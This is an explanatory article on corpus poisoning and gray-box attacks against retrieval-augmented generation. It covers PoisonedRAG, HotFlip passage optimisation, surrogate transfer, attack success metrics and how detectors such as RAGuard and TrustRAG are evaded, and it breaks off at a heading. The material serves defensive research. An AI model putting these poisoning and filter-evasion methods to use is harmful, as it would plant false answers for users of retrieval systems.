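# Gray-box attacks on retrieval-augmented generation: surrogate retrievers and token log-probabilities

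## What an attacker may know about a retrieval system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This lets an operator give a model recent or private information without retraining it, and it makes invented answers less common. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among RAG's applications. An attacker can influence the answers by getting a document into the searched collection, and may be able to work out what the collection holds by putting questions to the system.

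How much either attack can achieve depends a good deal on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, and can use them to compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read the text that comes back, as an ordinary user does. Gray-box access falls between the two. A gray-box attacker typically either optimises documents on a stand-in model, called a surrogate, in the hope that they will also work on the real one, or reads the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own words.

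### From question to answer

A RAG system joins a retriever, which finds documents, to a generator, the language model that writes the answer. Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits each document into passages and uses an embedding model, a neural network, to turn each passage into a list of numbers (a vector). The operator then stores the vectors and the text in an index. The embedding model is trained to give a question a vector close to those of the passages that answer it. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024), in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, used a small embedding model that produces 384 numbers for each passage.

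When a query arrives, the same model, or a partner trained jointly with it, turns the query into a vector q. The retriever compares q with the vector d of each stored passage. Dense retrievers, as *CamoDocs* (2026) calls retrievers of this kind, score the pair by dot product or by cosine similarity:

dot(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

cos(q, d) = dot(q, d) / (‖q‖ · ‖d‖)

Here ‖q‖ is the length of the vector q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The two formulas can rank passages differently. Take a query (1, 1) and two passages, A = (1, 1) and B = (3, 1). B has the higher dot product, 4 to 2. But A has the higher cosine, 1 to about 0.89, because it points in exactly the query's direction and cosine ignores length. So an attacker who tunes a passage against a dot-product retriever can raise its score by making its vector longer as well as by improving its direction, but the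 gain from length vanishes if the real system uses cosine.

The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring passages. Anderson and colleagues set k to 4. The software puts these passages into a template with the question, and the generator writes its answer from the result. A poisoned document is one that an attacker places in the collection to change what the system retrieves or answers. One collection that Zou and colleagues attacked had 2,681,468 passages, and a poisoned document must outscore nearly all of them to be retrieved. It must then sway the generator. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and an attacker can meet either one without meeting the other.

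### Log-probabilities

The generator produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the query, the retrieved passages and the tokens it has already produced. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as in the formal model of a RAG system in *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025).

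Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The answer then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Products of many such numbers become tiny, so programmers add logarithms instead:

ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.105 − 0.223 − 0.693 ≈ −1.02

That sum is the answer's log-probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero, the more likely the answer.

Log-probabilities are useful to an attacker because they reveal changes too small to alter the output text. Suppose a small edit to a poisoned document raises the probability of the answer's third token from 0.5 to 0.6. The text on the screen stays the same, so an ordinary user would conclude that the edit did nothing, but the answer's total log-probability rises from −1.02 to −0.84. An attacker who revises the document word by word can use such increases to decide which edits to keep, whereas the unchanged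 text would give no guidance.

### A grid of access

An attacker may know one part of a RAG system thoroughly and another not at all. A grid helps to set this out, with a row for each thing the attacker might know about and a column for each kind of information.

| | Nothing | Output text | Scores or probabilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retriever** | Model unknown, no way to query it | The ranked list of passages | The similarity score of each passage | All parameters, hence gradients |
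| **Generator** | Model unknown, no way to query it | The written answer | Log-probabilities of the answer's tokens | All parameters, hence gradients |
| **Document collection** | Contents unknown | Passages that the system quotes or cites | Statistics, such as how the embeddings are distributed | (No weights) a full copy |
| **Users' queries** | Topics unknown | Sample queries | How often users ask each one | (No weights) the exact wording of the query under attack |

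In the lower rows, the last column means complete knowledge, because documents and queries have no weights. Arzanipour and colleagues use a similar but coarser classification. They treat access to the models and knowledge of the data as independent, which gives four types of adversary. One is an outsider who has seen part of the collection, and another is an insider who can inspect the models but has never seen the documents. They say that which of these two is stronger depends on the attacker's goal. Their scheme has no gray-box level, since it counts partial access to a model's internals as white-box.

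Poisoning always requires the ability to insert a document, which nothing in the grid gives an attacker. An attacker who has the weights of both models but no write access to the collection can compute an excellent poisoned document but cannot insert it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise lists capabilities and knowledge under separate headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, takes as its realistic case an attacker who can write to the database but cannot read or delete, much like a user who uploads files to a shared system. Whether outsiders can write depends on the application around the index. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that FAISS, a common library for vector search, does not record who owns a document or who may add one.

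The attack papers mostly assume, rather than measure, how often real deployments let an attacker put text into the corpus. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, but that figure covers one public source and is little evidence about a company's internal files. *ToxicRAG* (2026) allows its attacker one inserted document per question and treats the question of who would have such access as out of scope.

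An attacker can also insert text indirectly. Some AI agents save notes from their conversations and search them later. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants malicious records using only ordinary queries, because the agent itself writes the records into its memory. Attacks on privacy require no insertion. In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a given document is in the collection using only questions and the system's answers.

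### What "gray-box" means

The term "gray-box" has no settled meaning. *Glue pizza and eat rocks* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an attacker who has the retriever's weights but no access to the generator's parameters, the stored documents or the users' questions. Anderson and colleagues (2024) use it for one who knows neither the retriever nor the generator, but who can see the log-probabilities of the generated tokens and can train a classifier on documents already known to be in or out of the collection.

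Research on language models outside retrieval has a third usage. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) classifies attacks only by the signal they use. White-box methods use gradients, grey-box methods use output logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities), and black-box methods use only final predictions.

NIST's definition covers all of these. It defines gray-box attacks as those in which the attacker's knowledge lies between black-box and white-box. Its examples are an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters, one who knows the parameters but not the training data, and one who has data distributed like the training data and knows which features the model uses. The definition is sensible but not much help for classifying attacks. Under evasion, which means fooling a trained classifier,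 NIST classifies attacks that read a model's confidence scores as black-box, although Li and colleagues would call them gray-box. NIST also lists transfer from a surrogate as a black-box method for evasion, but calls it the most popular gray-box method for attacks that corrupt training data to degrade a model.

In their survey of RAG attacks, Tran and colleagues use "gray-box" both for attacks that transfer from a surrogate and for attacks in which the attacker can see log-probabilities. But in their summary of threat models, they list token-level probabilities under white-box access to the generator.

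The meaning of "black-box" has also shifted. In PoisonedRAG's black-box setting, the attacker cannot query the retriever. In *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, the black-box attacker can query it and see the ranked documents. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026), which covers systems that retrieve from a graph of facts, also counts an attacker who can see rankings as black-box. *The Silent Saboteur* (2025) trains a surrogate retriever to imitate the target's rankings and has "Black-Box" in its title. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, prefers "limited-access black-box" for surrogate transfer. *ToxicRAG*, in which the attacker tests documents on their own language model, is more careful than most and describes its attack as black-box with respect to the victim's components, but "not as knowledge-free".

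| Threat model | Its own label | Retriever | Generator | Collection | Queries | Inserts documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, weaker attacker | Black-box | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Exact question | Yes |
| Zou and colleagues, stronger attacker | White-box | Weights | Nothing | Nothing | Exact question | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues | Gray-box | Weights | Nothing | General sources and type of content | Nothing | Yes |
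| Anderson and colleagues | Gray-box | Nothing | Log-probabilities | Some documents of known status | Not needed | No |

The attackers in the second and third rows both have the retriever's weights and face a closed generator, but one paper calls this white-box and the other gray-box. If anything, the "white-box" attacker has the easier job, since that attacker also knows the exact question.

An attacker can use a surrogate with or without querying the target. In direct transfer, the attacker optimises documents on a public retriever without querying the target. This attacker learns nothing about the target, can only guess what sort of model it is, and stays in the first column of the grid. An attacker who trains an imitation surrogate on the target's own rankings belongs in the second column, because collecting those rankings requires querying the target. Calling both attacks "black-box"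 hides the difference that matters most to a defender, which is whether the attacker had to query the system first.

### Why a stand-in might work

An attacker has some chance of guessing the retriever, because many retrievers are public. Contriever and ANCE, which recur throughout this research, are free to download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as Tan and colleagues note. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) tested seven retrievers, all from public repositories. ChatRTX, a RAG framework from the chip maker NVIDIA, also used a published retriever by default when Zou and colleagues examined it. If an operator keeps such a default, the surrogate and the target can be the same model, which gives the attacker white-box access to the retriever without breaking into anything. These examples come from research models and one product as it stood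 in 2024, so they show that the situation occurs but not how common it is now.

The other reason is older than RAG. In 2013 two groups, one led by Szegedy and one by Biggio, independently used gradients to find small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Researchers soon noticed that an example built to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture, an observation that *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) traces to papers from 2014 and 2016. By then Papernot and colleagues had turned it into a procedure. As NIST summarises it, the attacker queries the target, trains a substitute model on its replies, attacks the substitute with gradients, and sends the result to the target. Others skipped the queries and attacked several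 public models at once, reasoning that an example that fools all of them will probably fool the target too. In explaining why examples transfer, several studies found that different networks learn overlapping decision boundaries. Demontis and colleagues found that transfer depends on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

In one experiment, attackers who knew only part of a system flipped nearly half as many of its correct labels as attackers with full access. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, altered images to fool classifiers that label memes as hateful or harmless. With full access to the model, they flipped 98% of correct labels. Attackers who had only the training data, and built their own model from it, flipped 44% on average. Attackers who had only one public component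 of the system, an off-the-shelf object detector, flipped 45%. Those with neither used ordinary public image classifiers as surrogates and flipped 12 to 17%, compared with 5 to 8% for random noise.

These numbers do not carry over to retrievers. The classifiers had two labels, so an attack only had to push an image across a single boundary, whereas a poisoned passage has to outscore nearly everything in a collection. An attacker can also change an image by tiny continuous amounts, but can change text only by swapping tokens. However, the surrogate's vector space does not need to match the target's, because the attacker transfers only the passage, which the target embeds afresh. A passage that scores well on the surrogate because it is about the question should rank highly in any competent retriever, but there is no particular reason to expect the same of one that scores well because of a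 quirk in the surrogate's weights.

### Counting successes

The usual measure for the retrieval half of an attack is the hit rate at k, or HR@k:

HR@k = queries with a poisoned document among the first k results / all queries tested

Researchers measure the attack as a whole by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed, but they define success differently. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* reports a "top-k attack success rate" that is the same as HR@k and involves no generator. Research on image classifiers often uses a fooling rate, which Gu and colleagues calculate only over examples that already fooled the surrogate. If 40 of 100 attempts fool the surrogate and 20 of those 40 fool the target, the fooling rate is 50%, although only 20% of all attempts worked.

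Even when researchers judge an attack by the generator's answer, whether it counts as a success can depend on the criterion they use. In an invented example, a bridge opened in 1932 and an attacker wants the system to say 1937. With the poisoned document in place, the system answers, "One source gives 1937, but the bridge opened in 1932." Substring matching, which looks for the target answer anywhere in the output, would count this as a success, but a second language model judging whether the output endorses 1937 would count it as a failure. A researcher who can see probabilities might instead check whether the poisoned document made the correct answer less likely. If the correct answer's probability fell from 0.36 to 0.20, its log-probability fell from −1.02 to −1.61, and the attack worked by that standard, although the user still got the right year. Substring matching can also make the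 opposite error, missing a successful attack because the system wrote the wrong year as "nineteen thirty-seven".

Qian reports several of these measures. In the white-box test on Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions, a poisoned document reached the first ten results for 84.6% of queries, and GPT-4, acting as a judge, found that the generator endorsed the false answer for 57.5%. The two figures differ by 27.1 percentage points, so reporting only the first would make the attack look considerably more alarming. GPT-4's judgments can be wrong, although they agreed fairly well with those of Claude 3 Opus (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

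The same paper shows that ASRs from different studies are hard to compare without details of the experiments. Zou and colleagues reported 97% on Natural Questions, judged by substring match, while Qian's re-run of their method reached 48.2%. Qian's stricter criterion accounts for some of the drop, but Qian also inserted one document per question instead of five, and used different target answers and a different collection. The two figures alone don't show how much each change contributed. Qian's collection was smaller, with 361,000 passages against 2.7 million, which if anything should have helped the attacker.

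## Poisoning with no model access: copying the query into the document

The easiest way to get a poisoned document retrieved is to copy the expected question into it. The attacker needs no weights, scores or queries to the target. Zou and colleagues used this method in the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, and it works well enough that an attack built on a surrogate retriever is worth the extra effort only if it works better.

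### Two parts, written separately

PoisonedRAG builds each poisoned document from two pieces of text joined end to end, P = S ⊕ I. The first piece, S, gets the document retrieved, and the second, I, carries the false answer. The attacker writes I first. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 30 words in support of the false answer, then checked that a language model would give that answer when given only this text. If the check failed, GPT-4 tried again, needing fewer than three attempts on average. The attacker runs the check on their own model, so it requires no access to the target's generator.

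The two versions of the attack differ only in S. In the black-box version, S is simply the question Q. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's weights and looks for the S that brings the document's vector as close as possible to the question's:

S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

Here f_Q and f_T are the retriever's encoders for questions and passages, and Sim is the dot product or cosine similarity. The search starts from the question and swaps tokens one at a time, guided by the gradients. It took about 26 seconds per document, while copying the question took about a millionth of a second. Since neither version uses anything from the target's generator, the difference between their results shows how much access to the retriever's weights helps the attacker.

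### Why a copied question ranks highly

If a retriever uses the same encoder for questions and passages, a passage that consists only of the question has the same vector as the question, so their cosine similarity is 1. But when Zou and colleagues inserted documents that only repeated the question, the retriever found all of them and the generator gave the false answer only 3% of the time on Natural Questions. The attacker therefore also needs I, the text written to elicit the false answer. Adding I moves the document's vector away from the question's, but usually not far, because I is about the same subject.

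A rough calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Contriever averages the vectors of a passage's tokens. Suppose the question has 10 tokens and I has 30. If we ignore how tokens influence one another inside the network, a quarter of the document's vector comes from the copied question. Let the question's vector have length 1, and let its dot product with the average vector of I be 0.6. Then

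dot(q, d) ≈ 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70

The copied question has raised the score from 0.60 to 0.70, which matters a great deal if many honest passages score between the two.

When Zou and colleagues inserted I without the copied question on Natural Questions, the share of inserted documents that reached the first five results fell from 96% to 48%, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 69%. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, the share of inserted documents in the first five results fell from 89% to 36%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the copied question was unnecessary because 99% of the inserted documents reached the first five results without it.

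The method does not depend on one retriever's weights, so it generally carries over to other retrievers. With ANCE, or with a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, at least 91% of the documents with copied questions reached the first five results on every collection. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave each inserted passage its own variant of the question. 86% of these passages reached the first five results with Contriever and 81% with ANCE, but only 43% did with DPR, an older retriever. This may be because DPR encodes questions and passages with two separate networks, so identical text can get different vectors.

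### What the gradients added

Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each collection. They inserted five documents per question, and the retriever passed five passages to the generator. They judged success by substring matching. The success rates below are averages over eight generators of the time, from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

| Collection | Clean passages | Inserted documents retrieved, black-box | Inserted documents retrieved, white-box | ASR, black-box | ASR, white-box |
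|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 96% | 100% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% | 100% | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 89% | 94% | 91.1% | 89.3% |

Averaged over all three collections, the black-box attack succeeded 93.9% of the time and the white-box attack 94.0%. The gradients improved retrieval a little where there was room to, but this hardly affected the answers. Zou and colleagues suspect that token swapping slightly damages the meaning of the text, and that a question at the start of a passage may help steer the generator.

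The white-box version was also more sensitive to the retriever's similarity measure. When the retriever ranked passages by cosine instead of dot product, the share of white-box documents retrieved on MS MARCO fell from 94% to 76%, while the share of black-box documents rose from 89% to 93%. Under cosine, copying the question succeeded more often than the white-box attack on all three collections.

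### From 97% to 48.2%

Zou and colleagues reported a 97% attack success rate on Natural Questions, with PaLM 2 as the generator, in a setup that favours the attacker. There were five poisoned documents for five retrieval slots, and nearly all of them were retrieved, so the generator usually saw no unpoisoned passage. Qian's re-run reached 48.2% with GPT-4 as judge and 64.3% with substring matching. The stricter GPT-4 criterion therefore accounts for 16.1 points of the 48.8-point drop, and the other 32.7 points are lost even with substring matching.

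The choice of generator probably explains little of the loss, since Qian used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Zou and colleagues reached 97% with a Llama 2 of the same size. The drop from five documents to one is a more likely cause, because the success rate of Qian's attack, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57.5% to 69.2% with three documents per question instead of one.

The share of retrieved text that is poisoned may also help explain why the success criterion mattered so much more in the re-run. When Zou and colleagues checked answers by hand instead of by substring matching, their black-box success rate for GPT-4 dropped only from 97% to 92%. A generator given only poisoned text is unlikely to mention the correct answer, but one given four clean passages and one poisoned one may well mention both answers, which substring matching counts as a success.

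However, the 48.2% probably comes from the white-box version, not from copying the question. Qian reports an optimisation time of 12 minutes per document and an average perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) of 412.6, against 28.4 for ordinary passages. Copying a question takes no time and leaves readable text. The re-run shows how much the protocol matters, but not how well a single document with a copied question would do under the same rules.

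A small collection can raise the success rate just as much. *ToxicRAG*, which also uses a single document and a language model as judge, reports success rates of 86 to 91% on Natural Questions, but with only 115 to 127 clean passages in the collection. Almost any document on the right subject would be retrieved from a collection that small.

### The same comparison under defences

Zou and colleagues' main results are for undefended systems and generators that are now old. In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared black-box and white-box access again, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which are newer but still small. They tested one undefended configuration and eight with a defence. They took 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, searched the full collections, inserted five documents per question and retrieved five passages. They counted an attack as successful only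 if the response contained the false answer and not the correct one.

They ran two attacks, PoisonedRAG and their own, which they call DND. Some defences look for groups of retrieved passages that resemble one another, so DND uses four passages that support the false answer in different styles, with different arguments and little shared wording. A fifth passage casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer, then presents the false answer as the result of a later check. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer as well as the question.

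In DND's black-box version, each passage carries a variant of the question. In the white-box version, each carries a prefix optimised with the target retriever's own gradients, again starting from the question. The text of the passages is already fixed by then, and the attacker learns nothing from the generator or the defence in either version. These are the success rates, averaged over the 27 combinations of generator and configuration:

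| Attack | Collection | Black-box | White-box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA | 53.4% | 52.3% | −1.1 |
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 54.1% | 52.3% | −1.8 |
| DND | HotpotQA | 67.4% | 68.4% | +1.0 |
| DND | Natural Questions | 60.6% | 65.8% | +5.2 |

Access to the retriever's weights added 0.8 points on average. With access held fixed, switching from PoisonedRAG to DND added between 6.5 and 16.2 points, or 12.6 on average. An attacker would therefore have gained much more from better prose than from better access to the retriever.

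Some configurations show larger differences than the averages, in both directions. Each entry in the next table is the white-box success rate minus the black-box rate for one configuration, in percentage points, averaged over the three generators.

| Configuration | How it works | PoisonedRAG, HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | DND, HotpotQA | DND, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
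| Undefended | – | +0.3 | +5.3 | +0.3 | +5.7 |
| InstructRAG | Generator learns to reason past bad passages | −0.7 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +5.7 |
| TrustRAG | Removes clusters of similar passages | 0.0 | −0.7 | +7.3 | +8.3 |
| SeCon-RAG | Clustering plus checks for conflicts | +0.3 | +2.3 | +11.7 | +8.7 |
| RAGuard | Removes passages with odd perplexity or very high similarity to the query | +2.7 | −35.0 | +4.7 | +4.0 |
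| RobustRAG | Answers from separate passages, then combines | −2.3 | +1.3 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Astute RAG | Weighs passages against the model's own knowledge | −2.7 | +0.7 | −9.0 | −0.3 |
| ReliabilityRAG | Keeps a set of passages that agree | −3.0 | +3.0 | −0.3 | +3.3 |
| RAGDefender | Groups similar passages and removes suspects | −4.7 | +4.7 | −3.3 | +5.3 |

Each generator answered only 100 questions per configuration, so differences of two or three points mean little. The 35-point drop against RAGuard on Natural Questions is much larger, with PoisonedRAG succeeding 58% of the time when it copied the question and only 23% when it used gradient optimisation. Without RAGuard, gradient optimisation would have raised PoisonedRAG's success rate on this collection by 2.3 points instead of lowering it by 1.8. Token swapping produces text with high perplexity and unusually high similarity to the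 query, which are the signs RAGuard screens for. That cannot be the full explanation, because DND's white-box passages carry the same kind of prefix and did slightly better than its black-box ones.

DND did better with white-box access in 25 of the 27 combinations on Natural Questions, but on HotpotQA it did better in 11, worse in 11 and the same in 5. This is probably because gradients had little left to improve on HotpotQA. In a separate run with black-box DND, 98% of the inserted passages reached the first five results on HotpotQA, while the reported averages imply only about 73% on Natural Questions.

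DND gained most from white-box access against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, and better ranking may not be the main cause. Optimising each prefix separately also makes the inserted passages less alike. On HotpotQA, the average cosine similarity between PoisonedRAG's five passages was 0.90 with copied questions and 0.70 with optimised prefixes. For DND's passages, it fell from 0.71 to 0.66. But lower similarity is not enough by itself, because PoisonedRAG's white-box passages were about as dissimilar as DND's black-box ones and still succeeded only 2% of the time against TrustRAG, compared with 29% for DND's. Shared wording seems to matter too. When Chen and colleagues removed DND's limits on shared wording, the proportion of retrieved poisoned passages that survived the clustering filter fell from 90.5% to 42.9%.

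The white-box attacker had the target's own gradients, which a surrogate can only approximate. The gains in the table are therefore a rough upper limit on what a surrogate could add for an attacker who knows the question and uses this kind of optimisation. In the undefended system, the gain was under 6 points on Natural Questions and almost nothing on HotpotQA. A better optimiser might raise this limit.

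Copying the question into the passage does, however, make the passage easy to spot. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted the question from the front of each of PoisonedRAG's published passages for Natural Questions, changing nothing else. Their own implementation of RAGuard missed 19% of the passages with the question in place and 76% without it. A detector that only checked whether a passage contained the user's question caught every poisoned passage that did, and wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean ones.

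Deleting the question had little effect in this test, and 93% of the passages still reached the first ten results. That is much higher than the 48% that Zou and colleagues found, but Kumar and Sahaym searched about 24,000 documents instead of 2.7 million, used a different retriever and counted ten results instead of five. An attacker may be able to leave the question out of passages in a small collection and avoid the most obvious detector, but including it seems to help a good deal in a large one.

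### When the attacker doesn't know the wording

All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows exactly what the user will type. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question five times and left the poisoned documents unchanged. They meant this as a test of a defence in which the operator automatically rewords every incoming question, but it also tests an attacker who guesses the question and gets the wording wrong. The generator was PaLM 2, with five documents per question and substring matching as before.

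| Collection | ASR, black-box | ASR, white-box | Documents retrieved, black-box | Documents retrieved, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% → 87% | 97% → 93% | 96% → 83% | 100% → 94% |
| HotpotQA | 99% → 93% | 94% → 86% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| MS MARCO | 91% → 79% | 90% → 81% | 89% → 70% | 94% → 80% |

When the copied question's wording was wrong, the attack's success rate fell by a modest 6 to 12 points. The lead of the white-box version, which has access to the retriever, in documents retrieved grew from 4 points to 11 on Natural Questions and from 5 to 10 on MS MARCO. Even so, the average success rates stayed almost equal, at 86.3% for the black-box version and 86.7% for the white-box one. On HotpotQA, every inserted document was still retrieved, so the drop in success there must have come from the generator.

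Qian reports that 32.3% of successes failed when the question was reworded, for an attack optimised on the target retriever. This loss is larger than Zou and colleagues found, partly because Qian required an attack to survive three rewordings, whereas Zou and colleagues averaged over individual rewordings. If each rewording independently defeated 12% of successful attacks, about 68% would survive all three, which matches Qian's result. Rewordings of one question probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the true loss per rewording is probably higher than 12%, but still closer to Zou and colleagues' figures than 32.3% is.

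GPT-4's rewordings keep the meaning of the question, but real users' questions may differ more from the one the attacker copied. Zou and colleagues also attacked an agent that writes its own search queries, so the retriever may never receive the copied question. The black-box attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO, well below the 91 to 99% it achieved against the ordinary system. The change in wording may account for only part of the drop, because the agent can also search several times and find more unpoisoned text.

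## Passages optimised token by token and moved to another retriever

Copying the question into a passage works only if the attacker knows roughly what the user will ask. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used a retriever's weights to optimise a handful of passages, aiming to make it return them for thousands of questions the attacker had never seen. An attacker without the weights could optimise the passages on a public retriever and rely on direct transfer to the target, but in published tests this has almost always failed.

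### How the search works

Zhong and colleagues built on HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 for fooling text classifiers. HotFlip changes one token at a time and uses gradients to decide which replacements are worth trying. The attacker has sample questions q₁ to qₙ and looks for the passage a that is most similar to them on average:

a = argmax over a′ of (1/n) · [f_Q(q₁) · f_T(a′) + … + f_Q(qₙ) · f_T(a′)]

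As before, f_Q and f_T are the retriever's encoders for questions and passages. Testing every possible replacement would take far too long, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and each test means running the whole passage through the network. HotFlip therefore estimates the effect first. Let e_old be the vector that represents the current token at the network's input, e_new the vector of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the average similarity with respect to e_old. To a first approximation,

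change in average similarity ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

Since e_old · g is the same for every candidate, the attacker can rank candidates by e_new · g alone, which one matrix multiplication computes for the entire vocabulary.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Embed the sample questions and sort them into clusters of similar questions, one cluster for each passage to be inserted.
2. For each cluster, start from a random 50-token passage from the collection.
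3. Draw 64 questions from the cluster, pick a random position in the passage and compute the gradient there.
4. Shortlist the 100 tokens with the highest estimated similarity.
5. Try each of the 100 in the passage, measure the real similarity and keep the best one. Then return to step 3, for 5,000 rounds in all.

That amounts to as many as 500,000 trial replacements per passage. The result is gibberish with a few relevant words. One passage optimised for basketball questions, for instance, contained words associated with a team and a player. Zhong and colleagues could distinguish such passages from ordinary ones almost perfectly by the probabilities that GPT-2, an old and small language model, assigned to their tokens.

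### A token that helps in one retriever and hurts in another

An invented example shows how a passage optimised on one retriever can fail on another. Retrievers A and B both represent a passage by the average of its tokens' vectors and score it by dot product with the question's vector. Both represent the question as (1, 0), so a passage's score is the first number in its vector. The best legitimate passage scores 0.6 in each. The attacker has access only to retriever A and wants to replace "lamp" in the passage "harbour lamp".

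| | Retriever A | Retriever B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of "harbour" | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.1) |
| Vector of "lamp" | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| Vector of "velvet" | (1.6, −0.4) | (−0.4, 0.9) |
| Score of "harbour lamp" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score of "harbour velvet" | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Score of "harbour harbour" | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each token contributes half of the average, so the gradient is half the question's vector, (0.5, 0). HotFlip estimates the gain from "velvet" as (1.6 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.7. The estimate is exact here because this retriever only averages token vectors. The passage's score in A rises from 0.5 to 1.2, which puts it first. In B, "velvet" has a different vector, so the same edit lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.2.

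A search run on A picks "velvet" because its value there is 1.2, compared with 0.8 for "harbour", and nothing in A shows that the high value is specific to A. Repeating "harbour" would have put the passage first in both retrievers. In real networks, tokens also influence one another, so the attacker has to test the shortlisted tokens, and two retrievers can differ in more ways.

### Success on the retriever under attack

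Zhong and colleagues optimised passages on the training questions of Natural Questions or MS MARCO, inserted them into the same collection and tested them on other questions. With Contriever, a single passage ranked in the top 20 results for 84% of the Natural Questions test questions (HR@20). The attack was less effective on the other retrievers, but with 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, it succeeded on at least half of the questions for every retriever.

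In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, three researchers at the University of Amsterdam reran the published code and wrote a faster version. The table gives HR@20 in per cent with 50 inserted passages. All five retrievers date from 2022 or earlier.

| Retriever | Natural Questions: original | Rerun | Faster version | MS MARCO: original | Rerun | Faster version |
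|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 80.9 | 96.0 | 95.4 | 34.9 | 95.3 | 90.7 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 18.8 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 28.3 | 24.4 | 31.5 | 16.3 | 25.6 | 30.2 |
| ANCE | 34.3 | 34.5 | 43.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 19.5 |

The rerun differs most from the original paper on the fine-tuned Contriever, which it found much more vulnerable than Zhong and colleagues had reported. One passage reached 48.4% of questions on Natural Questions in the rerun, compared with 0.5% in the original. The Amsterdam researchers suspect a misprint. The rerun's MS MARCO figures are probably rough, because all five rates are multiples of 1/43, which suggests a test on 43 questions instead of the 6,980 that the paper lists.

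The faster version cut the time per passage from 4 hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. It uses the fact that the average of many dot products equals one dot product with the average vector:

(1/n) · (q₁ · d + … + qₙ · d) = ((q₁ + … + qₙ)/n) · d

The attacker can therefore average the question vectors once and optimise the passage against that average, instead of comparing it with every question. At these speeds, 50 passages take about 12 hours instead of 200 on one graphics processor, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle.

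The attacker doesn't need questions from the system's own users either. Zhong and colleagues optimised 50 passages for Contriever on Natural Questions and inserted them into other collections. The passages appeared in the results for 94% of questions about finance and 97% of those from the question-and-answer site Quora. The Amsterdam researchers used passages from the collection instead of sample questions. On two small collections, poisoned passages amounting to 0.01% of the text appeared in the results for more than 80% of questions with either version of Contriever. That is about one passage in the smaller collection, which has 8,674. The same attack had very little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a stronger retriever from 2023.

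### Why Contriever is so easy to attack

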